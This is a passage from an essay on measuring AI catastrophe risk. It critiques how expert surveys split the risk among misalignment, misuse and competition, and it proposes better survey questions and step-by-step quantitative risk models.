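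All these numbers assume that a prevented catastrophe never happens by another route. Without rivals, a company might still build the same dangerous system three years later. If that were true in 15 of the 45 cases, ending the race would prevent 30 catastrophes and delay 15. If a question covers only the risk before 2050, a delay past that date counts as prevention. A three-year delay is valuable, especially if people use it to learn how to control the system, but it is worth less than preventing the catastrophe permanently.

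Removing a cause can also create new dangers. For example, a company without competitors might find it easier to seize power with its AI systems, which would be misuse. The respondent's 100 catastrophes don't include any that arise this way, because they all come from the world as she expects it to be, so dividing them more finely wouldn't show this side effect.

### Setting priorities

A share gives some idea of how large a problem is, but a funder needs to know how much the risk would fall if more people worked on it. Suppose total risk is 10%, with misalignment accounting for 6 percentage points and misuse for 2. Suppose also that a thousand people work on misalignment and fifty on misuse, and that a hundred more people could cut either misalignment risk by 1% (0.06 points) or misuse risk by 5% (0.1 points). They would then reduce total risk more by working on misuse, even though its share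 is a third of misalignment's.

The 59 guests at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security rated whether, "on the current margin", people tackling existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each kind of risk. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was −0.14 for misaligned AI and +0.78 for takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state.

Respondents mentioned considerations other than how much they feared each scenario, so a headline such as "experts fear human dictators more than rogue AI" could misrepresent their answers. One wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. Another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. A third thought all the problems were very important and answered mainly by how neglected each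 was. Someone who thought misaligned AI was by far the largest danger could still have answered −1 if they believed work on it already had enough money and people.

"On the current margin" is also ambiguous. A critic in the comments suspected that some attendees wanted everything to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. Two attendees could agree that work on misaligned AI should grow, but more slowly than work on other problems, and still answer +1 and −1. Their average would be 0, so they would look satisfied with the present level.

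The same critic had objected to how the organisers chose their guests, and the organisers partly conceded the point. Another commenter named five groups with their own views on existential risk, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of them were "decently" represented. The result is therefore best read as one community's view of its own spending.

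The national security survey has a different problem, because its best-known figure comes from a ranking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 replied between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the US government. Respondents ranked their top three AI threats to national security:

| Threat | Ranked it in their top three |
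|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The 72% counts everyone who chose misuse, whether they ranked it first, second or third, so it isn't a share of the danger and doesn't prove that misuse was the most common first choice. To account for ranking, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also gave each threat three points for first place, two for second and one for third. If everyone who chose misuse had ranked it third, and everyone who chose disinformation had ranked it first, misuse would have averaged 0.72 points and disinformation 1.53.

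The order of concerns also depended on the subject. When 42 specialists ranked AI risks to nuclear weapon systems, 62% included faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations, and 62% included people trusting such recommendations too readily under time pressure. Neither risk requires anyone to misuse AI. A reader could use this one survey to argue either that "national security experts" worry more about malice or that they worry more about accidents.

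Another question asked respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies. Software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, and each of the other five came within two points of an equal share. Most people spread their points over nearly all six. They may have judged that all six deserve money, but the pull towards equal shares would produce the same result. The survey can't separate the two explanations because everyone saw the same six options.

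### A better set of questions

Researchers can make scenario shares much more useful by collecting the information that a single share leaves out. They can ask for the total probability of a clearly defined event with a date, and for the probability of each *combination* of causes. They can tell respondents how to decide whether a cause was necessary. For example:

> 1. What is the probability that, before 2100, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, in a catastrophe that would not have happened if AI had stayed as capable as it is today?
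>
> 2. Suppose this happens. Which of these factors were necessary for the catastrophe? Divide 100% among the eight possible combinations.
>
>    Misalignment: AI systems pursued goals that their developers and users did not intend.
>
>    Misuse: people deliberately used AI to do harm, outside a war.
>
>    Competition: companies or states took risks with AI for fear of falling behind.
>
>    Count a factor if this catastrophe would not have happened without it, with everything else as similar as possible. The order of events does not matter. If a company skips safety tests because of a rival and its AI system then takes over, count both competition and misalignment, unless the company would have skipped the tests anyway.
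>
> 3. Now suppose that, from today, fear of falling behind no longer leads companies or states to take risks with AI. What would your answer to question 1 be?

The event in question 1 can happen only once, so respondents needn't wonder which of several disasters to describe. Its final clause rules out catastrophes that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, which confused some respondents in 2020. The respondent with 100 catastrophes would answer question 2 like this:

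| Factors the catastrophe needed | Share |
|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 35% |
| Misuse only | 10% |
| Competition only | 0% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 0% |
| Misalignment and competition | 30% |
| Misuse and competition | 15% |
| All three | 0% |
| None of the three | 10% |

Readers can now add up the rows that include competition to get 45%, or the rows that include misalignment or competition to get 80%. They can also split the shared cases equally among their causes. The rows don't show the order of events, so a researcher who wants shares by proximate cause would have to ask for them separately and state that rule in the question. The results still depend on which causes are listed. War isn't on the list, so the 15 catastrophes that needed war and misalignment appear under "misalignment only", and the 10 that needed war alone appear in the last row.

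Question 3 measures replacement. If she answers 10% to question 1 and expects nothing to replace the catastrophes that need competition, she should answer 5.5% to question 3. An answer of 7% would mean she expects a third of those catastrophes to happen before 2100 by some other route. To keep the survey short, each respondent could be asked this question about one randomly chosen factor.

Researchers could measure the effect of the list itself by showing half the respondents, again chosen at random, a version with the last row broken down into described examples, such as fragile infrastructure or war. The difference between the halves would show how much the wording matters, though not which wording is right. This requires a large sample. If individual answers typically lie about 20 points from the mean, two random halves of a 75-person survey will often differ by 5 points by chance, and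 only an effect of about 9 points or more would stand out. With 1,300 respondents, an effect of 2 or 3 points would stand out. Shuffling the order of the factors is easy, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues didn't do it, and they acknowledge that the order may have influenced the answers.

### What finer questions cost

The number of combinations doubles with each added factor. Three factors give 8 rows, four give 16, six give 64, and the 24 risks in the Delphi study would give more than 16 million. Respondents won't tolerate many more than eight rows. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that asking experts for every variable in its risk model was "far too cumbersome" and that asking for one overall judgement was too hard. A version in between worked for the eight experts who completed it.

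One compromise is to ask only about the overlap that matters most. For misalignment and competition, three numbers are enough: the share of catastrophes that need misalignment, the share that need competition, and the share that need both. With the respondent's answers of 65%, 45% and 30%, a reader can calculate that removing both would prevent 80% of catastrophes (65 + 45 − 30).

More detailed answers can seem more accurate than they are when there is little evidence behind them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who doubted that more complex models were justified with so little evidence to fill them in. The sample question has the same weakness, since a respondent who has never thought about catastrophes with two causes will still give eight numbers that add up to 100%.

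An alternative to asking about whole catastrophes is to model the path to each one step by step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose representative scenarios and describe each as a chain of events. They estimate the risk without AI, then choose evidence of how much AI helps, such as scores on tests of hacking ability. Experts translate that evidence into changes at each step, and a computer simulation combines their estimates. The calculation is:

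risk = how often someone starts the chain × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm if it does

For example, suppose 50 groups each attempt two cyberattacks a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, so one attack a year succeeds on average. If each successful attack causes $200 million of damage, the expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI raises the second success rate from 20% to 60%, the expected damage triples to $600 million. The model therefore shows where a defence would help most, which the share of risk assigned to misuse can't show.

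Steps can be linked, just as causes can occur together. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat the steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at one is likely to be good at the others. Suppose experts think AI is equally likely to turn out good at all three steps of an attack, with an 80% chance of success at each, or poor at all three, with a 20% chance at each. The average chance for each step is then 50%, and treating the steps as independent gives 12.5% for the whole chain. The correct figure is 26%, the average of 51.2% (0.8³) and 0.8% (0.2³). Modelling these links requires more estimates, because five variables have ten pairs and ten variables have 45.

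A model that covers only some scenarios leaves out the risk from the others, so its total is often a minimum estimate of the overall risk. This omission matters less for choosing between defences than for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give widely different estimates of the expected damage but still rank three defences in the same order.

Researchers can include competition in a chain by estimating how it affects particular steps. If a company would skip a crucial safety test 60% of the time with a rival close behind and 20% of the time without one, the race makes the whole chain three times as likely. But Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that develop through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market, and many structural scenarios are of this kind. Kasirzadeh's gradual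 collapse has no single chain to break into steps, so researchers would still have to ask experts about it as a whole.
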